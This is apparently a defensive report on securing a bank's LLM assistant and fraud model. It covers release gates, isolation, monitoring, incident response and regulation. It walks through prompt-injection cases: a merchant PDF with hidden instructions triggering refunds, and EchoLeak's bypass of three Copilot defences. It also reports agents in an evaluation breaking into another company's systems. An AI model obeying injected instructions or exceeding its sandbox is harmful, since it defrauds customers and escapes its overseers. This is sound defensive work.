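*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a pipeline that promoted, held or rolled back each version of an LLM application over 38 evaluation runs. In the first run, the application succeeded at all 59 tasks but scored only 50% on evidence coverage, and the pipeline rolled it back. Every version would have passed ordinary software checks. The safety pass rate was stable, averaging 97.1% with no clear trend, but a few safety tests kept failing.

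None of these pipelines runs attacks against a predictive model. Openlayer, a supplier of evaluation software, comes closest, with gates for accuracy, differences between demographic groups, whether source documents support the answers, and regression against the previous version. Those gates could test a fraud model's ordinary performance, but not its resistance to evasion. Red Hat separates predictive models from LLMs. According to its *Evaluating AI systems*, the platform's bias and drift metrics don't work with LLMs, and installing the metrics service alongside LLMs can cause errors.

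The bank will probably have to build the connection itself. It can run the fraud model's evasion test as a separate job that returns an error code on failure, and require both this job and the assistant's test job to pass before a release that affects both systems. EvalHub lets developers write adapters for other test frameworks, so the fraud results could appear in the same place as the assistant's.

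### Testing the gate itself

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes testing a release gate by planting a known fault and checking that the gate catches it. This is useful because a gate that has never blocked anything may be either working well or disconnected. The harness's developers removed key safety rules from the prompt of a ticket-handling application. The share of results that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another, and the gates rejected the altered application on both.

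Any gate should catch a fault that large. A subtler fault, which biased where the application sent tickets, also failed both times. But on one dataset compliance fell by only two points, which is about one ticket in the sample of 60. A gate strict enough to fail a version over one ticket would often fail sound versions too.

The bank can plant two faults in its test copy each month. One removes the refund limit from the gateway, and the other slightly weakens a guardrail threshold. The bank should also try a run that times out. All three tests should block the release, each for the expected reason.

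The existing assistant may well fail the gates when the bank first switches them on. Aucestovar, a security architect who adds simulated attacks to build pipelines, reports that the first run often fails and regards that as the point. False alarms are also common, so somebody has to review the early failures before developers start fixing them.

### Keeping tests away from live systems

An automated red team sends thousands of hostile instructions to an assistant that can issue refunds. If the test copy still has the production key for the refund tool, a successful attack will trigger a real refund. The bank should give the test copy its own keys, which work only with a simulated payment system, and confirm before each run that the real system rejects those keys.

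The pipeline also needs keys to reach the models and store results. Red Hat advises keeping them in a secret store and out of configuration files. EvalHub goes further by splitting each test into two containers (isolated packages of software). One runs the test, which may include user-written code, and the other holds the keys and forwards the results. A malicious test would therefore have no keys in its own container to steal.

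Tests can expose real customer data even when every tool is simulated. If the assistant leaks an account history during a test, the text goes to the judge, which an outside supplier may run, and then into reports that developers can download. The invented accounts in the test copy prevent this, but the bank also has to remove names and account numbers from any live requests it adds to the harmless set. It has to check the free text in those requests by hand, because customers mention personal details in unexpected places.

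Isolation has to cover the network too. In July 2026, AI agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems, according to the independent evaluator METR. The bank's test copy should be able to reach only the model, the judge and the imitation services, and its emails should go to a mailbox that never forwards them. Planted documents need their own search index, because a test PDF in the live index would be a real attack.

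Test software often relies on internet access. Red Hat's translation attack downloads its language models during the run unless the team has already stored copies. LM-Eval, another Red Hat evaluation tool, blocks internet access and downloaded code by default, and Red Hat warns that enabling either is a security risk. The bank should download and check what it needs beforehand, and leave both settings off. After each run, it should delete the test copy, including the assistant's memory, so that an instruction planted in one run can't affect the results of the next.

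## Monitoring and incident response in security operations

The assistant can pass every release gate and still face an attack that nobody tested. The bank then learns about the attack from its logs or its customers. Its SOC already collects records from servers, networks and staff accounts, but needs several other kinds of record to investigate an attack on an AI system.

### What the SOC needs to receive

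*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what to record for 14 categories of threat. The table adapts part of that list to the bank and adds the fraud model.

| Record | Contents | What an analyst can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail decisions | Score, threshold, decision | Repeated blocks, or scores just under the threshold |
| Tool calls | Arguments, result, any staff approval | Unusual amounts or recipients |
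| Retrieved sources | Document ID, who uploaded it and when | One file that keeps turning up in flagged conversations |
| Identities | Customer, session, account the assistant acted under | A customer's session using staff powers |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tools, guardrails | Trouble that began with a change |
| Memory changes | What the assistant stored, and from which source | Outsiders' text that later sessions rely on |
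| Fraud model activity | Payment details, score, decision, model version | Drift, or bursts of similar payments |

Most of these records only need to be stored. The SOC gets an alert when a record matches a rule or when a guardrail stops producing records, because a lack of records could mean either that the guardrail is broken or that there was nothing to record.

Query bursts on the fraud model are fairly easy to recognise. An attacker copying the model or searching for its threshold sends many requests that differ only slightly, such as a run of declined payments a few dollars apart. The attacker may spread these requests over many cards, so the bank should count them by shop and device as well as by card.

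Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or scores. One common measure, KL divergence, compares today's distribution p with a reference distribution q:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Suppose 1% of payments normally score just below the blocking threshold, and today 2% do. With only two groups, those payments and all the others, the result is:

D = 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.99) = 0.004

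A value of zero means no change, so 0.004 would probably not trigger an alert. But the number of payments just under the threshold has doubled, and a thief's successful attempts tend to fall in that group. The bank should therefore track it separately. A rise may still be innocent, for example in the week before Christmas.

### An example log record

The following record uses invented values to describe one refund. The customer had only asked when a bicycle would arrive, but the assistant retrieved the merchant's PDF containing the hidden instructions.

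```
time                         10:12:44
gen_ai.conversation.id       conv_81f2
gen_ai.agent.version         4.7
gen_ai.response.model        [exact model version]
gen_ai.prompt.name           customer-chat
bank.prompt.version          31
bank.customer                c_5520, verified by app login
bank.request.topic           delivery date
gen_ai.retrieval.documents   doc_9107, doc_0033
bank.document.source         doc_9107: merchant upload
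bank.guardrail.text          score 0.41, threshold 0.60, allow
gen_ai.tool.name             issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   payment p_77140, amount 150.00
bank.guardrail.refund_rule   version 8, allow
gen_ai.tool.call.result      accepted, pays out tomorrow
```

Both guardrails allowed the refund, so a log of blocked requests would not include it. An analyst can still notice that the assistant paid a refund in a conversation about delivery, just after reading a merchant's file. The score of 0.41 is useful too. If the same file scores about 0.4 in hundreds of conversations, somebody should read it.

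The names that begin with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one step that points to the step that started it. All the spans from one request form a trace. The record above combines what would normally be separate spans for the document search, the model call and the refund. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that older conventions covered web requests and database calls but not the invocation of an agent.

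These conventions are unfinished. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and labels them "Development". They had no official release as of 21 August. The bank should keep its own table of field names so that a renamed field doesn't silently disable an alert.

The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version or for guardrail decisions. Suppliers record these decisions differently. Microsoft records each guardrail check in its own span, attached to the model or tool call that the check protects, with the decision and the reason for it. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* adds the policy's ID and version, and the risk's category, score and severity. NeMo Guardrails records which check ran and whether it stopped the request. A bank that uses both products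 has to convert one format to the other before it can search the records together.

Default settings can also leave gaps. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* explains that NeMo leaves out the text of prompts and replies unless developers turn on content capture, because the text may be sensitive. NeMo's experimental engine also leaves out the reason for a block. If developers enable tracing on that engine but don't configure a component to receive the spans, the software discards every span without reporting an error. After each deployment, the bank should send a harmless test request and confirm that its record reaches the SOC.

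### Turning 1,699 alerts into a day's work

Earlier, the bank compared two thresholds for its input classifier. Setting A produces 10,890 alerts a day and the stricter setting B produces 1,699. At five minutes an alert, the SOC would need:

- Setting A: 10,890 × 5 / 60 = about 908 hours a day
- Setting B: 1,699 × 5 / 60 = about 142 hours a day

That would take about 113 analysts each day on eight-hour shifts for setting A and 18 for setting B, all year. Neither staffing level is realistic for one guardrail on one application.

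Grouping alerts by session reduces the number of cases. Attackers usually reword a blocked prompt and try again, while an honest customer rarely triggers more than one alert. Suppose setting B's 700 real alerts come from 70 sessions and its 999 false alarms from 900. The SOC then has 970 cases instead of 1,699. An analyst who opens one of the 70 attack sessions will probably also find attacks that the classifier missed, because they are in the same session as the ones it caught.

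The next step is to link each flagged session to what the assistant did. A flagged session goes into an urgent queue if the assistant tried to issue a refund or send an email. Suppose 40 of the 70 attack sessions and 45 of the 900 honest ones enter this queue. Analysts read all 85, at ten minutes each, and a random sample of 100 from the rest.

| Queue | Attack sessions | Honest sessions | Hours |
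|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, with an attempted refund or email | 40 | 45 | 14.2 |
| Random sample of the other flagged sessions | about 3 | about 97 | 8.3 |
| Total | about 43 | about 142 | 22.5 |

Three analysts can do this in a day. Almost half of the urgent cases are real attacks, so analysts have a reason to keep reading them carefully.

This approach leaves about 27 attack sessions a day unread. The assistant didn't try to use its refund or email tools in those sessions, but it may have given harmful advice or revealed someone's data. The bank should therefore also mark a session as urgent when the check on replies finds another customer's details. The SOC can use the random sample to keep estimating how many attacks the unread sessions contain, and read more of those sessions if the number rises.

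These savings depend heavily on how often honest customers use the tools. If half of the 900 honest sessions included a refund or email, the urgent queue alone would take 82 hours. Setting A flags ten times as many honest requests, so even with the same 5% share using the tools, its honest sessions would add 75 hours of urgent work.

The SOC has to group events linked to the merchant's PDF by document, because grouping them by session doesn't help much. Each customer who asks about the shop has a separate session, which may contain only one odd event. Twenty unexpected refunds in twenty sessions look like separate small mistakes until an analyst sorts them by retrieved file and finds the same PDF in every session.

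### The case for monitoring the whole system

Zhang and colleagues argue that deployed LLM applications need monitoring of the whole system more than further improvement of the models. Since no complex software is free of faults, they say, organisations should treat the compromise of an LLM application as a normal operating condition and prepare for it, as security teams already do for laptops and servers.

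They consider the alternatives, red teaming and guardrails, insufficient. Red teams work at intervals and test attacks that somebody has already thought of, so they lag behind new ones. Each guardrail checks an input, an output or a series of actions, but not the whole workflow, so an attack spread over several steps can pass every check if each step looks acceptable by itself.

For example, suppose a merchant's file states on Monday that the bank has pre-approved refunds for a faulty product, and the assistant stores this in its memory as a fact. On Thursday, a customer mentions the product and the assistant issues a refund. The file reads like an ordinary notice, saving a note is permitted, and the refund is within the limit. An analyst can see the attack only if the log connects Thursday's refund to the stored note and the note to Monday's file. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording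 who wrote each memory entry and which entries the model used for each reply, which would provide both links.

There is some evidence that such chains work on real products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports one that Rein Security, a security vendor, says it found at a major retailer. This is the vendor's account of its own discovery, so it deserves some caution.

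The argument is convincing about what separate guardrails miss, but it doesn't establish how much monitoring would catch. It comes from a position paper without experiments, so there are no detection rates or false positive rates for the signals it recommends. The paper covers 43 routes of attack. Suppose the bank had one alert for each, and each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of the others. The share of harmless requests with at least one flag would be:

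1 − 0.999⁴³ = 4.2%

That is about 42,000 requests a day, or 3,500 analyst hours. The bank would do better to store most of these signals for investigations and base its alerts on a few that involve money or customer data.

Storing traces costs comparatively little. At an illustrative 50 kilobytes per request, a million requests a day produce 50 gigabytes of traces. To limit the delay from extra checks, Zhang and colleagues recommend running lightweight filters before an LLM.

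A bank that rents its model cannot collect some of these signals, because they depend on the model's internal state or on the memory of the machine running it, and the supplier controls both. According to the paper, rigorous logging is infeasible with access only to inputs and outputs. The bank can still log its own prompts, documents and tool calls, which cover most of what it needs to trace a refund.

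Logging more data also gives attackers more to steal. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers took prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, which passes requests to such companies, then removed 125 connections from its list of those eligible for zero data retention. The bank can limit its exposure by sending document IDs and scores to the SOC and keeping the full text in a separate store that analysts open only for a particular case.

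### Responding to an injected refund

Suppose the bank has the $3,000 daily cap on refunds per merchant. The bicycle shop reaches it at 11:00, after 20 refunds of $150, and the SOC receives an alert. The traces show that all 20 conversations retrieved the same PDF and that none of the customers had asked for a refund. The response then has six steps.

1. **Contain the attack.** The analyst switches off the assistant's refund and email tools but lets it keep answering questions. The analyst also removes the PDF from search results without deleting it. The refunds pay out the next morning, so the payments team can still hold all 20.

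2. **Revoke access.** The bank suspends the merchant's upload account and cancels any permissions the assistant still holds for pending refunds. It also ends every open conversation that has read the PDF, because the hidden text is still in the model's context. The merchant may be a victim too, if someone stole its password.

3. **Preserve the evidence.** The team copies the PDF, the passages in the search index, the traces and the assistant's memory, and records the exact versions of the model, prompts and guardrails. It has to do this before anyone changes the system. The assistant may not repeat its behaviour when investigators try the same conversation again, so the original trace could be the only proof of what happened.

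4. **Find every affected session.** Analysts search by document ID through all conversations since the upload, including those without alerts. If the instruction worked 2% of the time, 20 refunds imply about 1,000 conversations that retrieved the PDF. The other 980 may contain attempted emails or notes saved to memory. Analysts also search the index for the same text in other files.

5. **Fix the weakness.** The bank cancels the wrongful refunds and deletes the PDF, its copies in caches and any memory entries based on it. Developers can also correct the classifier, but asking customers to confirm each refund would be a stronger fix.

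6. **Add a regression test.** The red team stores the attack, several rewordings and a harmless PDF that resembles it. The bank switches the tools back on only after the assistant passes. The test should also confirm that the attack triggers an alert, since the SOC will depend on it next time.

Meanwhile, the bank's lawyers check whether the bank has to report the incident. Zhang and colleagues also list rolling back the model as a way to contain an attack. That could help if a recent update had weakened the assistant, but here the older version would retrieve the same PDF.

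### Responding to fraud-model evasion

When thieves get payments past the fraud model, each payment is a valid input that scores below the threshold, so the security team has no malicious file to remove. The team may also learn of the fraud late, because many customers notice a false payment only when they read their statement.

Containment therefore means blocking the stolen cards and adding a temporary rule for the pattern the thieves are using. If they are buying electronics for between $350 and $400, the bank could ask for an extra identity check on all such purchases. As an illustration, this might inconvenience 2,000 honest customers a day to stop 30 frauds. Lowering the threshold for every payment would affect far more people. Apart from the cards, the bank may have no access to revoke unless the attackers were querying the model through a business partner's account.

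Evidence is easier to use for the fraud model than for the assistant. Investigators can reproduce its mistake exactly if the bank saved the payment details and the model version. They can then change one detail at a time to find out what got the payment through, and search past payments for others like it.

The permanent fix, retraining the model, takes longer because it needs correctly labelled examples. Recent data contains successful frauds that nobody has disputed yet, which the bank would count as honest. Retraining on them immediately could teach the model to accept the new pattern. Once investigators have corrected the labels, the testers add any new trick to their list of changes a thief can make and rerun the whole evasion test. Fraud investigators should probably lead this response, with the SOC helping if there are signs of automated queries or a stolen copy of the model.

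### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is still one of the best-documented cases of indirect prompt injection in a commercial product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and company files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, because the attack worked when Copilot later retrieved the email to answer an ordinary question.

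*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how three defences failed in turn. A classifier for injected instructions missed the attack email because it read like a normal business request. A filter that removed outside links from replies recognised only some ways of writing a link. The last defence allowed the application to load content only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from elsewhere, so the data could leave through it.

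All three defences looked for known signs of an attack or known routes for data to leave. The underlying weakness was that the application could combine a stranger's email and confidential files in the same prompt and could also send external requests. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal documents and restricting access based on where text came from. They acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information.

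Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, one recent change removes certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This change blocks the route used here but is narrower than the separation they recommend. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database listed it as 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so the case is better evidence about defences than about how to respond to a live attack.

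A customer's SOC would have had little evidence of the attack. The email told Copilot not to mention the message, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the data left through an address that security staff had reason to trust. The most useful alert would have flagged a reply that drew on both an outsider's email and a confidential file and contained an outside link.

Detecting an attack requires the right logs, and the customer may not have them. In ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's research agent, the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the customer's own monitoring could miss it entirely. A bank that uses a supplier's assistant should therefore find out, before an incident, which logs the supplier will share and how to disconnect the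 assistant from email and files.

Attackers have continued to use the technique since both fixes. Criminals are now developing indirect injection tools aimed at agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In August 2026, another hidden input made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

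## What standards and laws ask for, and the evidence to keep

The traces that help the SOC investigate a wrongful refund are also evidence for auditors, regulators and courts. How much they can demand depends on whether they rely on a law, a formal standard or voluntary guidance. A law binds every organisation it covers. A formal standard states its requirements with "shall", but a company must meet them only if it claims to follow the standard or if a contract or law requires it to. Voluntary guidance is not binding, although a court may compare a company's conduct with it.

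### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which are mainly those used for purposes listed in the Act or built into certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy.

The EU AI Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It puts deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. An auditor looking for a test against adversarial examples should therefore check the cybersecurity part of the file.

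The Act doesn't say how much protection is appropriate. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in these provisions and hope that comparing them with machine-learning research will inform future standards and measurement methods. Until those methods exist, a company has to explain why it chose its test.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force six days before they were due to start. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay partly to late standards and guidance. The amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future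 of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The bank's fraud model may well fall outside Article 15, because the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The bank's lawyers should confirm this against the amended text. A model that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk. The testers could test it much like the fraud model, letting the search change what an applicant controls, such as the loan amount and stated purpose, but not the applicant's repayment history.

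Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the LLM inside the assistant, have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the model itself. A bank that only builds such a model into an assistant doesn't take on these duties. But the maker won't have tested the bank's refund tool, so the bank still needs its own red team.

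### ETSI's baseline and the ISO standards

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, gives the bank much more specific instructions. It sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

The standard assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt an AI system, and system operators run it. The bank has both roles for the fraud model. The assistant has two developers, the supplier of the LLM and the bank, which builds the application around it. These are the provisions that matter most for the bank's programme:

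| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test security before release, and again before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant technical skills |
| Models from others | Rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use | Get the developer's own test findings |
| Changes | Review the security risks of any new setting | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
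| Logs | Record system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| Incidents | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Make sure they can restore a known good state |
| Prompts | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts | Log every change to a system prompt |

A company could meet every requirement in the middle column while storing logs that nobody reads. It could also meet them if it raised a refund limit after reviewing the risk on paper, without rerunning any attacks. The bank should treat the last column as compulsory too, because that column covers most of its nightly tests and SOC work.

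The duty to rerun evaluations is especially useful because a supplier's attack success rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. But the standard sets no pass mark, so a company could satisfy the testing provisions with a weak set of attacks. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will still carry higher risk after an organisation applies controls. A separate document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system meets the standard. A supplier that claims to meet the standard should be able to show the bank that assessment.

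A company can meet EN 304 223 without complying with the AI Act. A standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU's Official Journal lists it for that purpose. EN 304 223 cites the Act only as background reading, so the bank should check the Journal before relying on the standard for this presumption.

Suppliers may also cite ISO standards. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, but auditors don't certify companies against it. They do certify against ISO/IEC 27001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages information security in general, so a certificate is weak evidence about evasion or prompt injection. If a supplier cites 27090, the bank should ask which edition it used, whether that was a draft, and which attacks it tested as a result.

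### NIST's control overlays

Many security teams already use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST is developing overlays that adapt this catalogue to AI systems, and says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, describes how the agency will build each overlay:

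1. Match the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue.
2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have. NIST assumes the "moderate" baseline, a standard set for systems whose failure would do serious harm.
3. Adapt the controls to the use in question.

The plan has an overview and four further volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, and agents. NIST intends organisations to combine them. The bank would use the predictive volume for its fraud model, and the generative and agent volumes for the assistant.

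The outline gives details only for predictive AI. It works through 11 controls and lists 48 more that NIST might include, among them penetration testing, output filtering and fail-safe procedures. Some of the worked examples match what the bank already does:

- **Least privilege.** Each training pipeline, scoring service and monitoring agent gets its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. At the bank, someone who took over the scoring service could then not change the fraud labels.
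- **Vulnerability scanning.** The organisation scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that it sets according to risk.
- **Quality metrics.** A model that misses the organisation's own metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks, should not go live. This is a release gate, and the organisation chooses the threshold.
- **Preventing exfiltration.** The organisation checks whether someone could extract training data or details of the model through normal use, and tests more often if the data is sensitive.

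The outline's two example uses are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* mentions credit underwriting as another use of predictive AI, but the outline doesn't work through a financial example. The bank would have to decide for itself how the controls apply to card payments.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. In October it renamed the project, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still contained only the January outline and no draft of any volume. The outline uses attack numbers from the 2025 taxonomy. The taxonomy's next edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is open for comment until 18 December, so NIST may have to revise parts of the mapping.

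A contract therefore can't yet require a supplier to meet the overlays, but the bank can use the outline to choose existing SP 800-53 controls and require those instead.

### Other US guidance

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader than the overlays. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), organises its advice around the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. It drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST now calls the project the Cyber SI Profile and in mid-November listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" (*Cyber SI Profile*).

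The Profile is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark. That is plausible, and a good reason to compare the bank's programme with the draft. It would still be too early to advertise compliance, because NIST may change the draft substantially.

A US national bank would probably pay more attention to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for examiners assessing banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) bases risk more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. By that reasoning, the assistant's refund tool deserves more scrutiny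 than its conversation.

The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents. The fraud model comes under the OCC's separate guidance on model risk, which OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) dates to 17 April. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Examiners can still ask about the subjects it covers, including whether monitoring would catch rare but harmful events as well as changes in average performance. One of the framework's six pillars is "assurance", meaning evidence that controls keep working.

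In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices, including collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as covering significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The refund caused by the merchant's PDF would not count, because an attacker directed it. The bank needs a wider definition, or its staff could leave prompt injection out of their incident reports.

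### The bank's evidence table

The table matches these requirements to work the bank already does. It includes a hypothetical loan model because the fraud model is probably not high-risk under the AI Act.

| Requirement | Test or control | Record to keep | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment (ETSI, shall) | Evasion tests on the fraud model; red teaming of the assistant | Attacks, allowed changes, results, and anything left untested | Lead tester |
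| Rerun evaluations on suppliers' models (ETSI, shall) | The bank's own attacks on each candidate LLM | The supplier's results next to the bank's, with the model version | Assistant's product manager |
| Grant only the permissions needed (ETSI, shall) | Refund rule; forged tool calls | The rule's history and the result of each forged call | Gateway engineer |
| Record system and user actions (ETSI, shall) | Traces; a test request after each deployment | The traces, and proof that the test record reached the SOC | SOC manager |
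| Maintain and test an incident plan (ETSI, shall) | Rehearsal of an injected refund on the test copy | Time taken for each step, and problems found | SOC manager |
| Test again after major updates (ETSI, should) | Regression and release tests | Results linked to the release manifest | Release manager |
| Meet the organisation's own quality metrics (NIST, voluntary outline) | Release gates | Each threshold and the reason for it | Model risk manager |
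| Address poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks (AI Act, binding for high-risk systems from December 2027) | Poisoning, evasion and membership inference tests on the loan model | Full test reports, and the accuracy stated in the instructions | Model risk manager |
| Show that controls still work (OCC, examiners' framework) | Faults planted in the test copy each month | Which gates blocked the faulty version, and for what reason | Internal audit |

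One record can meet several requirements, so the bank should store each test report once and link to it. If separate teams keep their own copies for the EU, the OCC and business customers, the copies will soon differ.

### What the records can prove

A good test record can prove which attacks the bank ran, on which version, and with what results, but not that the system would resist other attacks.

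Checklists often establish even less. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes yes-or-no checks, such as whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness test reports. The bank could answer yes to this check whether its fraud model had caught 5% or 81% of frauds under attack. An auditor should therefore read the report to check which changes the testers allowed and how many tries they made.

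The auditor also needs to know whether the bank tested the version that customers used. The auditor can check this, for example, by starting from a live conversation. The trace of the bicycle-shop refund shows version 31 of the prompt and version 8 of the refund rule. If the latest test report covers version 30 of the prompt, it is only indirect evidence about that conversation, even if every test passed.

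Checking a small sample of changes can miss some that skipped required tests. Suppose developers made 240 changes to the assistant in a year, and 12 went live without the required tests. An auditor who examined 25 changes at random would have about a one in four chance of finding none of the 12. Software can compare all 240 with the test results, leaving the auditor to investigate the mismatches and check that the software works.

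Records are also weak evidence if the people under review can edit them. The pipeline should send results directly to storage that developers can read but not change. It can add a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, recalculating the code will almost certainly give a different result. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but not that the test was good or that the judge's verdicts were right.

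The bank should keep failed and abandoned runs too. Otherwise, a developer could run a test five times and save only the one that passed. An auditor should be suspicious of a file with no failures, particularly since the monthly planted faults are supposed to produce some.

Keeping everything for ever would create problems, because the files contain working attacks and, in live traces, customers' personal details. The bank can give outsiders a summary and let auditors read the full attacks under supervision. When it no longer has a reason to hold a customer's conversation, it can delete the text and keep the versions, scores and decisions, as long as these don't identify the customer. It should keep the full text of conversations that are under investigation or in a legal dispute.

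Honest records can also count against the bank. If the lead tester lists customer uploads as untested in March, and an attack comes through an upload in September, the record shows that the bank knew about the gap for six months. Managers may be tempted to keep such lists vague, which would make it less likely that anyone tests uploads before September. Investigators could still work out from the missing test results that nobody had tested them.

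## Governance trade-offs: thresholds, independence and who decides

A gap such as the untested upload route can stay open for six months if nobody is responsible for deciding whether to test it, close it or accept the risk. Other decisions in the programme also stall, because each option has drawbacks for a different team. The bank should name one person to make each decision and agree beforehand what evidence will settle it.

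### Blocking too much or too little

Of the two thresholds compared earlier for the input classifier, setting A misses 100 attacks a day and blocks 9,990 harmless requests. Setting B misses 300 attacks and blocks 999 harmless requests. Suppose a wrongly blocked request costs the bank $2, mostly in calls to staff, and a missed attack costs m dollars on average:

daily cost of A = 100m + 9,990 × $2 = 100m + $19,980

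daily cost of B = 300m + 999 × $2 = 300m + $1,998

A and B cost the same when 200m = $17,982, so the break-even cost of a missed attack, m, is about $90. B is cheaper below that figure and A is cheaper above it.

The assumed $2 cost of a wrongly blocked request matters as much as the cost of an attack. If the true figure is $5, the break-even point rises to about $225. The product team has a reason to estimate this cost high, and the security team has a reason to estimate it low. Product should therefore support its estimate with records of what customers did after a block, and security should support its own with past incidents. The risk manager then chooses the setting.

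Average cost is a poor guide when rare losses are very large. Suppose 99,999 out of 100,000 missed attacks cost nothing and the other one leads to a $5 million theft. The average loss is $50 per missed attack, which makes B cheaper on average by about $8,000 a day, or $2.9 million a year. But B lets through three times as many attacks, so the chance of two or more such thefts in a year is about 30% with B and 5% with A. A bank that could absorb one of these losses but not two might sensibly pay the extra $2.9 million for A.

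The average is also hard to estimate from experience. With setting B, a three-month record has about a 76% chance of containing no such theft. A team relying on a record without one would conclude that missed attacks cost nothing.

The bank should therefore first limit the worst loss with caps in the gateway, then use average costs to choose the threshold. It can also use both settings. The classifier has already scored the customer's message, so the gateway can apply A's stricter standard only when the assistant tries to issue a refund or send an email. If 5% of harmless requests lead to such an attempt, the bank gets about 1,450 false alarms a day instead of 9,990.

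### Dividing the decisions between teams

Four teams know things that the others don't, and each has a reason to lean one way.

| Team | What it knows | What may bias it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | How the models fail and what retraining would change | Managers judge it on accuracy in normal use | Which model changes to propose |
| Product | What customers need | Launch dates | What the assistant offers, within the risk limits |
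| Security | How attackers work | It gets blamed for incidents but not for lost customers | Which attacks to run, and when to switch off a tool in an emergency |
| Risk | How much the bank can afford to lose | Examiners read its documents, so it may favour paperwork | Thresholds, release gates and waivers |

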